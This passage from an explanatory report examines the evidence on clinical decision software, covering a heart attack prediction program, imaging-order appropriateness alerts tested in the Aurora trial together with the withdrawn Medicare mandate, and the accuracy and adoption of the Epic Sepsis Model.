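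A shortage of data can explain why few people build or test such programs, but it explains less convincingly why hospitals don't use the ones that exist. The heart attack program was working by 2019, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. Hospitals have little evidence, however, that these products help patients. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that only 34 of 1,357 such devices had links to registered prospective trials, and that researchers had evaluated only three by outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

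The two explanations also overlap. Mullainathan and Obermeyer attribute the data shortage to incentives, since a hospital that shares its records bears the cost while others get most of the benefit. A hospital that pays for a careful trial faces a similar problem. If the program turns out to reduce testing revenue, the hospital will have paid for a finding that mainly benefits insurers and patients.

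### Trials of the program and its rivals

In February 2022, Baicker and Obermeyer wrote that they were conducting a randomized trial of the program. Progress seems to have been slow, since a project description from the NBER, the economics research organization that runs the trial, still places it "in the coming period". *Project 1* (2024), an NIH grant record, calls the trial HEARTSPOT and describes a plan to deploy the program through a large health system's patient records, with random assignment. The project runs until August 2029. The trial appears to have no published result yet, so nobody knows whether doctors will follow the program's advice or whether their patients will live longer.

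The grant pays for work on patients with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. Doctors may find a risk estimate especially helpful for people who have trouble describing their symptoms. But the original study excluded patients with known dementia and everyone aged 80 or over, so its results provide little evidence of how accurate the program will be for them. This makes it more important than usual for hospitals to validate the program on their own patients.

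UTHealth Houston (2025) reports on Queen of Hearts, an AI system that reads ECGs for a severe type of heart attack needing immediate catheterization. In a study of 1,032 patients at three hospitals, it raised sensitivity from 71% to 92% and cut the share of emergency calls to the catheterization team that were false alarms from 41.8% to 7.9%. It improved both figures by extracting more information from the ECG, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer's main program could not use. These figures measure diagnostic accuracy, not how many patients survived.

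A randomized trial in Australia, RAPIDxAI, followed patients for longer. It assigned 12 emergency departments to use an AI tool or continue with standard care for about 3,000 patients with raised troponin, according to the American College of Cardiology (2024). After six months, patients in the AI group had no fewer cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks or unplanned readmissions for heart trouble than patients who received standard care. Their doctors did prescribe recommended drugs more often and were better at choosing which patients should have an X-ray examination of the arteries, according to the European Society of Cardiology (2024). Every patient in the trial had already had a troponin test, so doctors had at least considered heart trouble. The trial therefore can't show whether software would help the patients Mullainathan and Obermeyer worry about most, whose doctors never suspected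 a heart attack.

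## Software that questions orders for scans

Some hospitals use software that checks a doctor's order for a CT or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan against medical guidelines and suggests a better test if the order looks inappropriate. The main purpose of this software is to reduce the number of billable tests, whereas the heart attack program would have cut testing revenue as a by-product of better choices.

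Congress voted in 2014 to make such software compulsory for Medicare outpatients. Medicare kept postponing the requirement and withdrew its rules in 2024. Hospitals welcomed the withdrawal. The evidence suggests they did so more because the law tied payment to billing data that Medicare's computers couldn't handle than to protect their income. The software also prevented very few scans in its first large randomized trial, so it threatened less revenue than its purpose suggests.

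### How the software scores an order

A doctor who orders a scan in the EHR chooses the scan, such as a head CT, and a reason from a list, such as "headache". The software looks up that combination, along with the patient's age and sex, and returns a score from 1 to 9. In ACR Select, a leading product, the scores come mostly from committees of the American College of Radiology, the radiologists' professional society. A score of 7 to 9 means the scan is probably appropriate, and a score of 1 to 3 means it is probably inappropriate. If the score is low, a pop-up can show it beside the scores of alternative tests. The doctor can then keep the order, cancel it or replace it.

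The score measures how well a scan suits the stated reason for it, not how likely the patient is to be ill. A head CT scores 3 for "headache" but 9 for "thunderclap headache", a sudden and severe kind. Unlike Mullainathan and Obermeyer's program, the software doesn't use past diagnoses or laboratory results, so a doctor who overrides it may have important information that it lacks. A doctor can also avoid an alert by choosing a more alarming reason.

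A false alarm from this software is an alert about a scan that the patient needs, and a missed case is a useless scan that it doesn't flag, so neither error is the same as missing a disease.

### The Aurora trial

Doyle, Abraham and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging*, tested ACR Select at Aurora Health Care, a nonprofit system with 15 hospitals and more than 150 clinics, mostly in eastern Wisconsin. They told 3,524 doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and other clinicians about the study, and 13 opted out. They randomly assigned the rest, 1,755 to see alerts and 1,756 to a control group. The software scored both groups' orders but showed the control group nothing. The trial ran for a year from December 15, 2016.

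Aurora set the alerts to target any order for a high-cost scan that scored below 7 and had a higher-scoring alternative. High-cost scans were CT, MRI, positron emission tomography (PET) and nuclear medicine scans, the last two of which use radioactive tracers. For the first four months the software also showed alerts for some other orders, but the results were similar under either definition of a targeted order. If the doctor chose nothing in response to an alert, the original order stood.

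The table gives results per clinician over the year, adjusted for how much each clinician ordered before the trial. The last column shows the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Orders | Control group average | Effect of alerts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Targeted scans | 17.0 | −1.12 | −2.11 to −0.13 |
| Targeted CT scans | 10.5 | −0.94 | −1.63 to −0.25 |
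| Targeted MRI scans | 5.1 | −0.11 | −0.60 to 0.39 |
| All high-cost scans | 108.3 | −1.74 | −5.90 to 2.42 |
| All low-cost scans, such as X-rays | 370.1 | −9.38 | −21.76 to 3.01 |

The alerts reduced targeted orders by about 6%, and CT scans accounted for about four fifths of the reduction. The alerts had no statistically significant effect on the total number of high-cost or low-cost scans.

Doyle and colleagues do not report how often doctors ignored alerts. Doctors who changed an order usually cancelled it and started a new one instead of editing it in the pop-up window, which made it hard to match each alert to what the doctor did next. But the fall in targeted orders implies that clinicians went ahead with roughly 93% of the orders the software flagged, or between 88% and 99% given the uncertainty in the estimate.

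Alert fatigue probably doesn't explain why doctors kept their low-scoring orders. The average clinician would have seen about one alert every three weeks, and even the quarter of clinicians who ordered targeted scans most often only about one a week. The alerts' effect also stayed roughly the same throughout the year. Doctors may have disagreed with a score based on so little information about the patient, or clicked past a window that kept their order by default. Doyle and colleagues suggest testing alerts that cancel a low-scoring order by default or display its cost and radiation dose. They did not test these designs or combine the alerts with reviews by supervisors.

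Even if doctors had followed every alert, the number of high-cost scans would have fallen by only about 5%, assuming they chose a high-cost alternative whenever one was offered. At the rate they actually complied, the same calculation gives a fall of about 0.3%, far too small for this trial to detect. Targeted orders made up about 16% of high-cost scans. For the average clinician, 69% of alerts offered at least one other high-cost scan as an alternative, so the software was better suited to replacing one expensive scan with another than to eliminating scans.

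Some of the 6% could also come from doctors choosing different reasons for the same scans. The researchers compared the reasons the two groups gave and found no significant difference, though they call their test limited. They didn't measure patients' health, so the trial can't show whether any of the scans doctors gave up would have found disease.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Doyle and colleagues cite several studies in which inappropriate scans fell by 50% to 80% after hospitals introduced such software. Those studies compared orders before and after the change, so some or all of the drop may have come from other efforts to reduce scanning or from an existing trend.

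Aurora's figures show how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Clinicians in the alert group placed targeted orders at a rate of 17.0 a year in the months before the trial and 15.3 during it, a 10% drop that would have looked like the software's effect in a before-and-after study. But the control group's rate also fell, from 17.7 to 17.0, so about two fifths of the alert group's drop would probably have happened without any alerts.

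A background trend of that size can't explain the difference between 6% and 80%, so the earlier hospitals may also have done more than show alerts. One of the studies tested a barrier to ordering low-yield scans, which is a stronger measure than an alert that a doctor can dismiss. Doctors may also respond more strongly in artificial settings. In a randomized study that used written descriptions of patients instead of real ones, decision support had a large effect on orders for brain CT scans.

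The Medicare Imaging Demonstration, a large federal test of such software, found little effect. Congress ordered the project in 2008, according to Yee's *RAND study questions whether decision support really works*. Four health systems and a company called National Imaging Associates recruited physician practices to take part. For six months the software rated orders without showing doctors the ratings, and for the next 18 months it gave them immediate feedback. The evaluators also compared these doctors with a matched group without the software, which makes the study more reliable than a before-and-after comparison alone.

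*Medicare Imaging Demonstration Final Evaluation* (Timbie, Hussey and colleagues, 2014) found only small changes in ordering. Doctors received no guidance on about two thirds of the relevant scans because the software couldn't rate the orders. This alone could hide an effect like Aurora's. If alerts removed 6% of the orders they covered but covered only a third of all orders, the overall reduction would be 2%. Aurora learned from the problem and stopped doctors from typing in their own reasons for ordering a scan, which left less than a quarter of its high-cost scans without a score.

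The demonstration and the Aurora trial are therefore more consistent with each other than with the before-and-after studies. Alerts alone probably improve a few orders and leave most unchanged.

### A mandate without a working claims system

Congress passed the Protecting Access to Medicare Act in 2014, before anybody had run a randomized trial of this software in practice. Under the law, a clinician ordering a high-cost scan for a Medicare outpatient would first have to consult approved software containing "appropriate use criteria", the guidelines behind the scores. According to CMS's *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*, the requirement covered doctors' offices, hospital outpatient departments (including emergency departments), surgery centers and independent imaging facilities. It didn't cover scans of hospital inpatients, for whom Medicare's fixed payment already gives the hospital a reason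 to avoid unnecessary tests.

Doctors did not have to follow the software's recommendation. Medicare would pay even for a scan with a low score, as long as the claim identified the ordering clinician, the software and its result. If that information was missing, the hospital and the radiologist would lose their payment, even if a doctor elsewhere had ordered the scan and forgotten to use the software. Ordering doctors faced a weaker penalty. Those whose orders most often departed from the criteria would eventually need Medicare's approval before a scan (prior authorization), but CMS never published a method for identifying them.

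CMS repeatedly delayed the mandate. RAND (2015), the research organization that evaluated the demonstration, expected it to begin in 2017. CMS instead opened a voluntary period in July 2018 and a testing period in January 2020, during which it paid claims whether or not they contained the new information. It extended the testing because of Covid-19 and later postponed the penalties until at least January 2023. In July 2022 it postponed them indefinitely, after what the American Hospital Association (2022) described as its own sustained campaign for a delay. In its 2024 fee schedule, CMS suspended the program and rescinded the rules effective January 1, 2024, having never denied a payment under them. The 2014 law is still in force, but CMS has set no date for restarting the program.

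CMS's main reason was that its claims system could not reliably tell which scans the law covered. Scans at critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural hospitals) were exempt, for example, so an automatic check might reject claims for scans that needed no consultation. Staff would also have had to copy information by hand from one organization's order onto another's claim, with many chances for error. The American College of Radiology's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule for Calendar Year 2024* quotes CMS as calling the requirement to report each consultation on the claim "an insurmountable barrier". CMS also worried that imaging centers would delay scans while waiting for missing information, and that patients might have to pay for scans that Medicare refused to cover.

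### What the opponents stood to lose

Problems with claims processing are the best-supported reason for the withdrawal, because even the program's supporters acknowledged them. The American College of Radiology (2023) called the program effective and evidence-based in its comment to CMS. But it agreed that wrongful denials were a serious risk and asked Congress to remove the reporting requirement. The California Hospital Association (2023) thanked CMS for recognizing that hospital billing systems made the policy unworkable.

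Doctors who order scans cared more about the paperwork. Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Sunsets Beleaguered Appropriate Use Criteria Program* describes the requirements as burdensome, costly and duplicative. The alerts would probably have taken little time, since scoring an order at Aurora usually added a second or two. Most of the work was passing the result to the hospital or imaging center and getting it onto the claim. In its comment, the American Hospital Association (2023) also objected to the administrative burden, along with wrongful denials and delays in care, and offered to help find another way to reduce unnecessary scans.

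The hospital association's comments on the program don't mention revenue from unnecessary scans. The omission proves little, because a trade group would be unlikely to tell regulators that its members wanted to keep performing such scans. A study of 24.2 million Medicare office visits gives better reason to think that income influences scanning in general. In *Study Finds Substantially Higher Imaging Use When Ordering Clinicians Interpret Their Own*, Gonzalez (2026) reports that the odds of a scan were 188% higher when the ordering clinician interpreted the images than when a radiologist did. If 10% of visits in the radiologist group led to a scan, about 24% would in the other group. The comparison wasn't randomized, and clinicians who read their own scans may see patients who need more of them. The study also comes from a radiology institute, and radiologists gain when other doctors send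 them scans to read.

The American Society of Nuclear Cardiology, which represents doctors who use a type of scan the law covered, lobbied against the mandate for almost nine years, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Medicare drops AUC requirement for advanced imaging, ASNC celebrates*. Its campaign began well before CMS began struggling with the claims system in 2018, so that problem can't have been its original objection. The society said it opposed the mandate because of the administrative burden. Its members also had fees to protect, and their opposition would look much the same with either motive.

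Hospitals had a different and more obvious financial worry, that billing errors would lead Medicare to reject claims for scans they had already performed. This gave even hospitals with no attachment to useless scans a good reason to oppose the rule. Suppose a hospital performs 1,000 outpatient scans for Medicare patients. If the software reduced scans by 1.6%, Aurora's best estimate for all high-cost scans, the hospital would lose the fees for 16 scans but save the cost of performing them. If billing errors then led Medicare to reject 5% of the remaining claims, the hospital would lose the fees for another 49 scans after paying to perform them, and patients may well have needed most of those scans.

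The radiologists' support also suggests that revenue alone does not explain attitudes to the program, since they earn fees from the scans that the software would discourage. But they had other interests, because their college wrote many of the guidelines in the software. In its comment, the college presented the program as a better alternative to prior authorization. Prior authorization is a real threat, because CMS is now expanding it for many spine, orthopedic and pain procedures, according to *Medicare's mixed message for spine and orthopedic practices* (Eydis, 2026).

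Research gives good reason to doubt the benefit, but that doubt seems to have had little influence on the decision. CMS continued to praise the software and estimated, by extrapolating from a pilot project in Minnesota, that the program could save Medicare $700 million a year. The Aurora results suggest much smaller savings. Medicare spent a little over $4 billion on high-cost scans in 2014, so a 1.6% reduction would have saved about $64 million that year, and the most favorable end of the trial's confidence interval would give about $220 million. Spending may have grown since, and fewer scans would also mean less follow-up care, but these effects would have to be very large to bring the savings to $700 million.

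Some organizations opposed the suspension because they had already spent money and staff time preparing for the mandate. The repeated delays penalized hospitals that had complied early, which may make others slower to prepare next time.

### The attempt to revive the program

Senators Marsha Blackburn and Catherine Cortez Masto introduced the Radiology Outpatient Ordering Transmission (ROOT) Act in May 2025, and a House version followed in October. Doctors would still have to consult the software, but CMS would collect the data directly from it, so hospitals would no longer have to report the consultation on each claim. Baugh (2026) explains in *Will Congress Revive Appropriate Use Criteria This Year?* that the bill also drops automatic prior authorization for doctors who often depart from the criteria. CMS would identify these doctors and send Congress a study in 2031, and any penalty would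 require a new law.

Baugh, who advises an association of imaging managers, writes that the old rules put its members' payments at risk and that the bill's version is much better. He also expects less resistance from the doctors who order scans. If those doctors accept the bill, it will be hard to tell which of their objections mattered most, because the bill removes both the paperwork and the only direct pressure on them to order fewer scans.

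The ROOT Act's sponsors have since attached it to something doctors want, a more generous formula for updating their Medicare payments. Both are in the Patients First Act, which physician members of Congress from both parties introduced on July 14, 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *Societies applaud introduction of Patients First Act*. In *AMA, state societies back Patients First Act*, the American Medical Association supports the package as a way to end annual payment cuts, so its endorsement is weak evidence of what doctors think of the software.

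The ROOT Act's savings are supposed to help pay for those higher fees. The American College of Radiology (2026) cites a projection that the bill would save Medicare about $2 billion over ten years and patients roughly $1.5 billion. The Medicare savings average about $200 million a year, which is less than a third of CMS's earlier estimate but still near the optimistic end of what Aurora's results would support. As of June 2026, the Congressional Budget Office, whose estimates Congress uses to judge a bill's cost, had not yet analyzed the ROOT Act. The bill may not save much, since it leaves doctors free to ignore every alert.

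### Scans that nobody ordered

The software can correct some kinds of under-testing. If a doctor orders a CT scan for a patient who would be better off with an MRI, the doctor may see an alert suggesting the MRI, and the patient may get a more useful test. But the software responds only to orders for high-cost scans, so a doctor sees no alert after ordering an X-ray for a patient who needs a CT scan, or after ordering nothing.

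The software cannot find a patient whose doctor never thought of a scan, because it reviews only the scans that doctors order. Lowering the alert cutoff from 7 to 4 would reduce alerts and raising it to 9 would increase them, but neither change would find these patients. To do that, the software would have to examine every patient's record and estimate the risk of disease, as the heart attack program does. Aurora's trial did not identify these patients either, because it counted orders and did not track what happened to people who went without a scan.

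The federal program had the same gap. The 2014 law aimed to make imaging more appropriate, which could in principle mean more scans for some patients, but it required clinicians to consult the software only when they ordered a scan. The ROOT Act would keep that rule.

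## The Epic Sepsis Model

Unlike the imaging software, the Epic Sepsis Model scores every adult in a hospital's emergency department and wards, whether or not anyone suspects an infection, so it could find patients doctors have overlooked. Epic Systems includes the model with its EHR software, which is one of the most widely used.

Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model after its release in 2018. At the University of Michigan, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and raised about seven false alarms for each case it caught. The second version is clearly more accurate, but most of its alarms are still false, and it is still unclear whether using the model saves lives.

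### Why an early warning could help

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in a hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Doctors treat it mainly with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% relative increase in mortality, for example from 10% to 10.4%. Most of this research compares patients whom doctors happened to treat sooner or later, so some of the difference may reflect how ill the patients were.

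Doctors may recognize sepsis late because its early signs, such as fever, a fast pulse and confusion, have many other causes. Every 15 minutes, the model uses the vital signs, laboratory results, medications, diagnoses and nursing assessments in each patient's electronic health record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, so a hospital that wants to alert staff at a 10% risk must first use its own patients' data to find which score corresponds to that risk.

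### The first version at Michigan

The first version used logistic regression, which adds up weighted pieces of information about a patient, and it applied the same weights in every hospital. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed it with data from 405,000 patient encounters. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of only 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%). Only 843 of those involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%, and the other 6,128 were false alarms. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

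An alert is most useful when doctors have not yet acted. Of the 843 patients whom the model correctly flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Doctors also gave timely antibiotics to about 60% of the sepsis patients the model missed, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, which leaves roughly 680 whom neither the model nor the doctors caught in time. The model therefore flagged 21% of the roughly 860 sepsis patients who went without timely antibiotics. It flagged 18% of all patients, so it identified those who most needed an alert at a rate barely better than random selection.

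Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one. It said each health system must balance missed cases against false alarms for each group of users. It also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

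Epic was right that the balance between false alarms and missed cases depends on who receives the alert. But a higher threshold would have raised the share of cases left unflagged, which was already 67%. Michigan's operations committee had chosen the threshold of 6, which was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each of the 183 patients.

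### Learning from doctors' suspicions

Epic's higher figure came partly from its definition of sepsis. The company identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic had in effect built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score.

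Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations to measure how much the model's accuracy depended on when its scores were taken. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87. When they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it fell to 0.62. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which can show that tissues are short of oxygen) before the patient met those criteria. With only the scores from before the first such order, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and sensitivity was 20%.

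The model had less information that early, which may explain part of the drop. But those are the hours when doctors would learn something new from a warning.

### Epic's other prediction tools

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled outside tests of Epic's prediction tools and compared the results with the company's own figures.

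| Tool | Pooled AUROC in outside tests | AUROC reported by Epic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.65 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Risk of death, to guide end-of-life care | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Epic's figure for the deterioration tool held up well, so the company did not overstate all of its figures. The pooled estimate for sepsis includes 922,754 patients, but its 11 sites are not all independent of each other. Nine belong to one hospital network, and the other two are the Michigan studies, which cover overlapping periods at the same medical center.

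The sepsis model's accuracy also varied widely between hospitals in the nine-hospital network, with AUROCs ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. It did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one fixed formula, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Epic also stopped using billing codes to define sepsis and adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of failing organs.

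*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had retrained it. The study compared the other results at the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity in each system.

| Measure | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
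| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Michigan had 1,345 encounters with sepsis and 31,297 without. At 60% sensitivity, the model would catch about 807 cases and miss 538. At 83% specificity, it would raise about 5,320 false alarms, or six to seven for every case it caught.

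The 60% figure overstates the share of Michigan's sepsis cases that version 2 caught. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if a complete blood count is not yet available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. This removed 30% of Michigan's cases, or about 580 patients. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity to about 42%. The model could not have warned anyone about these patients, though doctors were presumably already treating many of them.

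Version 2 still beat version 1 at every site and every threshold. At 60% sensitivity, version 1's positive predictive value ranged from 7% to 14%, so version 2 roughly halved the number of false alarms per true case. Version 2 also held up better on scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. On those scores, version 2's AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, and its median warning time for the cases it caught ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

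These AUROCs look better partly because the study included emergency patients who soon went home. A model can easily rank a patient with a sprained ankle below one with pneumonia. At Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area system, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 for all patients but only 0.75 for those whom doctors admitted from the emergency department, who are the patients a ward nurse works with.

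The thresholds in the table show why hospitals can't safely copy one another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have had fewer false alarms but caught less than 60% of its cases.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers applied Sepsis-3 in a way that counts only patients who eventually received antibiotics and had a culture taken. A patient who died of unrecognized sepsis would count as not having sepsis, and an alert for that patient would count as a false alarm. An alert could also cause the opposite error by prompting a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then help classify the patient as a sepsis case. This second problem was probably small in this study, since the share of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably when the hospitals switched versions.

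### One patient, many alerts

The positive predictive values in the table treat each hospital visit as a single event. But the median patient at Michigan received 93 scores, and a patient whose score stays above the threshold can trigger repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues therefore also checked whether sepsis followed within a set time after each score. With a 4-hour window, staff would have had to evaluate between 24 alerts (at Emory) and 69 (at Michigan) to find one true case. With a 12-hour window, the range was 21 to 35.

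Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing further ones about a patient for eight hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this, although they found that it doesn't make the alerts more accurate. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about silencing in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They tested version 2 without local retraining in three Boston-area hospitals, using the threshold of 25 that Epic suggests for a first evaluation. They found six false alerts for each true one when they counted patients, and 24 when they counted individual predictions. When they simulated eight hours of silence, the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

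Silencing alerts can lead staff to miss sepsis because patients who develop it often trigger a premature alert first. If a nurse checks such a patient at noon, finds nothing wrong and silences the alert, the software won't send another when the patient deteriorates at five. A hospital could reduce this risk by letting a sharp rise in the score override the silence, but neither study tested that.

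### Three definitions of sepsis

There is no single test for sepsis, so researchers have to decide which patients count as cases. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 of the model silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham and checked the same scores against three common definitions of sepsis. The SEP-1 definition comes from Medicare's quality measure for sepsis care, and the Adult Sepsis Event definition comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The positive predictive values are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against false alarms.

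| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model ranked patients best under the SEP-1 definition of sepsis, but a larger share of its alarms were false than under Sepsis-3 because fewer than half as many patients met the SEP-1 definition. A vendor could accurately advertise an AUROC of 0.94 even if a hospital rightly complained that about one alert in 15 was correct.

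Sepsis-3 accepts weaker evidence of infection than the CDC definition, which requires a sustained course of antibiotics. If a doctor starts antibiotics for a patient with failing kidneys and stops them two days later because the cultures are negative, the patient may be a sepsis case under Sepsis-3 and a false alarm under the CDC definition. The 2021 dispute was partly about which definition to use. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

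Changing the definition of sepsis did not fix the model's low precision. No threshold gave a positive predictive value above 50%, even at scores that few patients reached. With Sepsis-3 and a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all encounters, which works out to about 37,000 false alarms in less than six months across nine hospitals.

### Whether alerts speed up treatment

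A model with many false alarms could still save lives if it led doctors to treat sepsis sooner. The best evidence that Epic's model can do this is a randomized trial of version 1 that MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, ran in its emergency department in 2019. Patients received either standard care or standard care plus an alert in the EHR and a message to the department's pharmacist, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model used at 100+ hospitals has conflicting results*. The second group received antibiotics almost an hour sooner, Epic's director of nursing says in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Because the trial tested the alert and the pharmacist together, it can't show how much the score contributed.

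MetroHealth ran the model silently for nine months before choosing a threshold of 5, according to a presentation published by the Ohio Hospital Association (2021). Among patients with a suspected infection, that threshold flagged 89.5% of those who died or spent three days in intensive care, with a positive predictive value of 27%. These figures are much better than Michigan's, but the task was easier because doctors already suspected an infection in every patient counted. The alert would have come before antibiotics only 54% of the time.

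Other evidence is weaker or less favorable. Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) describes a study, presented at a 2022 conference, that compared patient records and found no effect on the time to antibiotics in the emergency department. Another study found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced an alert based on version 1. Dutta and colleagues warn that this study identified patients from billing codes, and that staff watching for sepsis may diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if care does not improve. Neither large validation of version 2 measured the model's effect on treatment or survival.

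### Why a weak tool spread

Hospitals could start using the sepsis model at little expense. Epic does not charge for it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, and it uses data already in the hospital's EHR. A competing product would need a contract and a connection to Epic's software. Patel and colleagues put Epic's share of the inpatient market at 41.3% in 2025, so a free model from Epic could reach hundreds of hospitals without being shown to be better than competing products.

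Epic also gives money to hospitals that adopt its recommended features. Its Honor Roll program, which began in 2017, has paid health systems as much as $1 million. The program requires an early-warning model for sepsis, although Epic says hospitals may use another company's model or their own. Michigan Medicine, whose researchers later reported flaws in Epic's model, received a $440,000 credit in 2018 (University of Michigan's *Michigan Medicine awarded $440,000 for health IT contributions* (2018)). New York City's public hospitals received $748,000 in 2025 (Becker's Hospital Review's *64 health systems make Epic's 2025 Honor Roll* (2025)). These awards cover many features besides sepsis prediction, so we can't tell from them how much any hospital gained from using the model. But a hospital that had to install some sepsis model would naturally choose the free one already in its software.

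Letting each hospital set its own threshold made sense, but it made the model's weakness harder to see. Moving the threshold would fix an immediate complaint about false alarms or missed cases, so staff could easily blame the settings for problems caused by the model's poor ranking of patients. To detect the poor ranking, a hospital had to link months of scores to patients' later diagnoses, and few had a reason to publish the result.

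Staff noticed the alerts even where nobody measured their accuracy. Doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*.

Epic told Wong and colleagues that as of August 2025, more than 100 organizations still used version 1, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2. Some may have kept version 1 because switching takes work. Epic recommends retraining version 2 on at least 35,000 encounters. Michigan's medical center sees that many in about four months, but a hospital with 5,000 a year would need seven years. Small hospitals could use version 2 without retraining, as Tuttle and colleagues did. In their study, its AUROC for whole hospital visits was 0.86, within the range for the four systems that had retrained it.

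### Does Medicare reward more alerts?

Medicare's SEP-1 measure records whether staff treating severe sepsis completed a set of steps on time, including blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics. Hospitals have reported their results for years. According to Murphy's *Severe Sepsis/Septic Shock Early Management Bundle part of HVBP on Jan. 1*, the measure also became part of Medicare's value-based purchasing program in fiscal year 2026, using data that hospitals began collecting in January 2024. That program withholds 2% of each hospital's base operating payments and redistributes the money based on performance.

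SEP-1 gives hospitals some reason to prefer a lower alert threshold. It lowers a hospital's score for treating a sepsis patient late, but not for giving antibiotics to a patient without sepsis. In the threshold rule, this increases the hospital's *B*, the benefit of acting on an ill patient, and leaves *C*, the cost of acting on a healthy one, unchanged.

But the amount at stake is small. On a stay paid at the 2026 base operating rate of $6,753, 2% is $135. If SEP-1 determined a twentieth of a hospital's score, about $7 per stay would depend on it, or $70,000 a year for a hospital with 10,000 traditional Medicare stays. Needless tests and antibiotics for admitted patients could easily cost the hospital more, because Medicare's fixed payment does not rise to cover them.

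Extra alerts improve the score only if they speed up treatment for patients whom Medicare later counts. Singh doubted that version 1 could do this, since it added so little to what doctors already knew. Alerts might hurt a hospital's score if they led staff to diagnose more patients with sepsis than they could treat on schedule. But a sepsis diagnosis can bring a higher payment for the stay, so the hospital might still make more money overall. The validation studies don't report whether hospitals lowered their thresholds once SEP-1 affected their income, so its influence on alerting is unknown.

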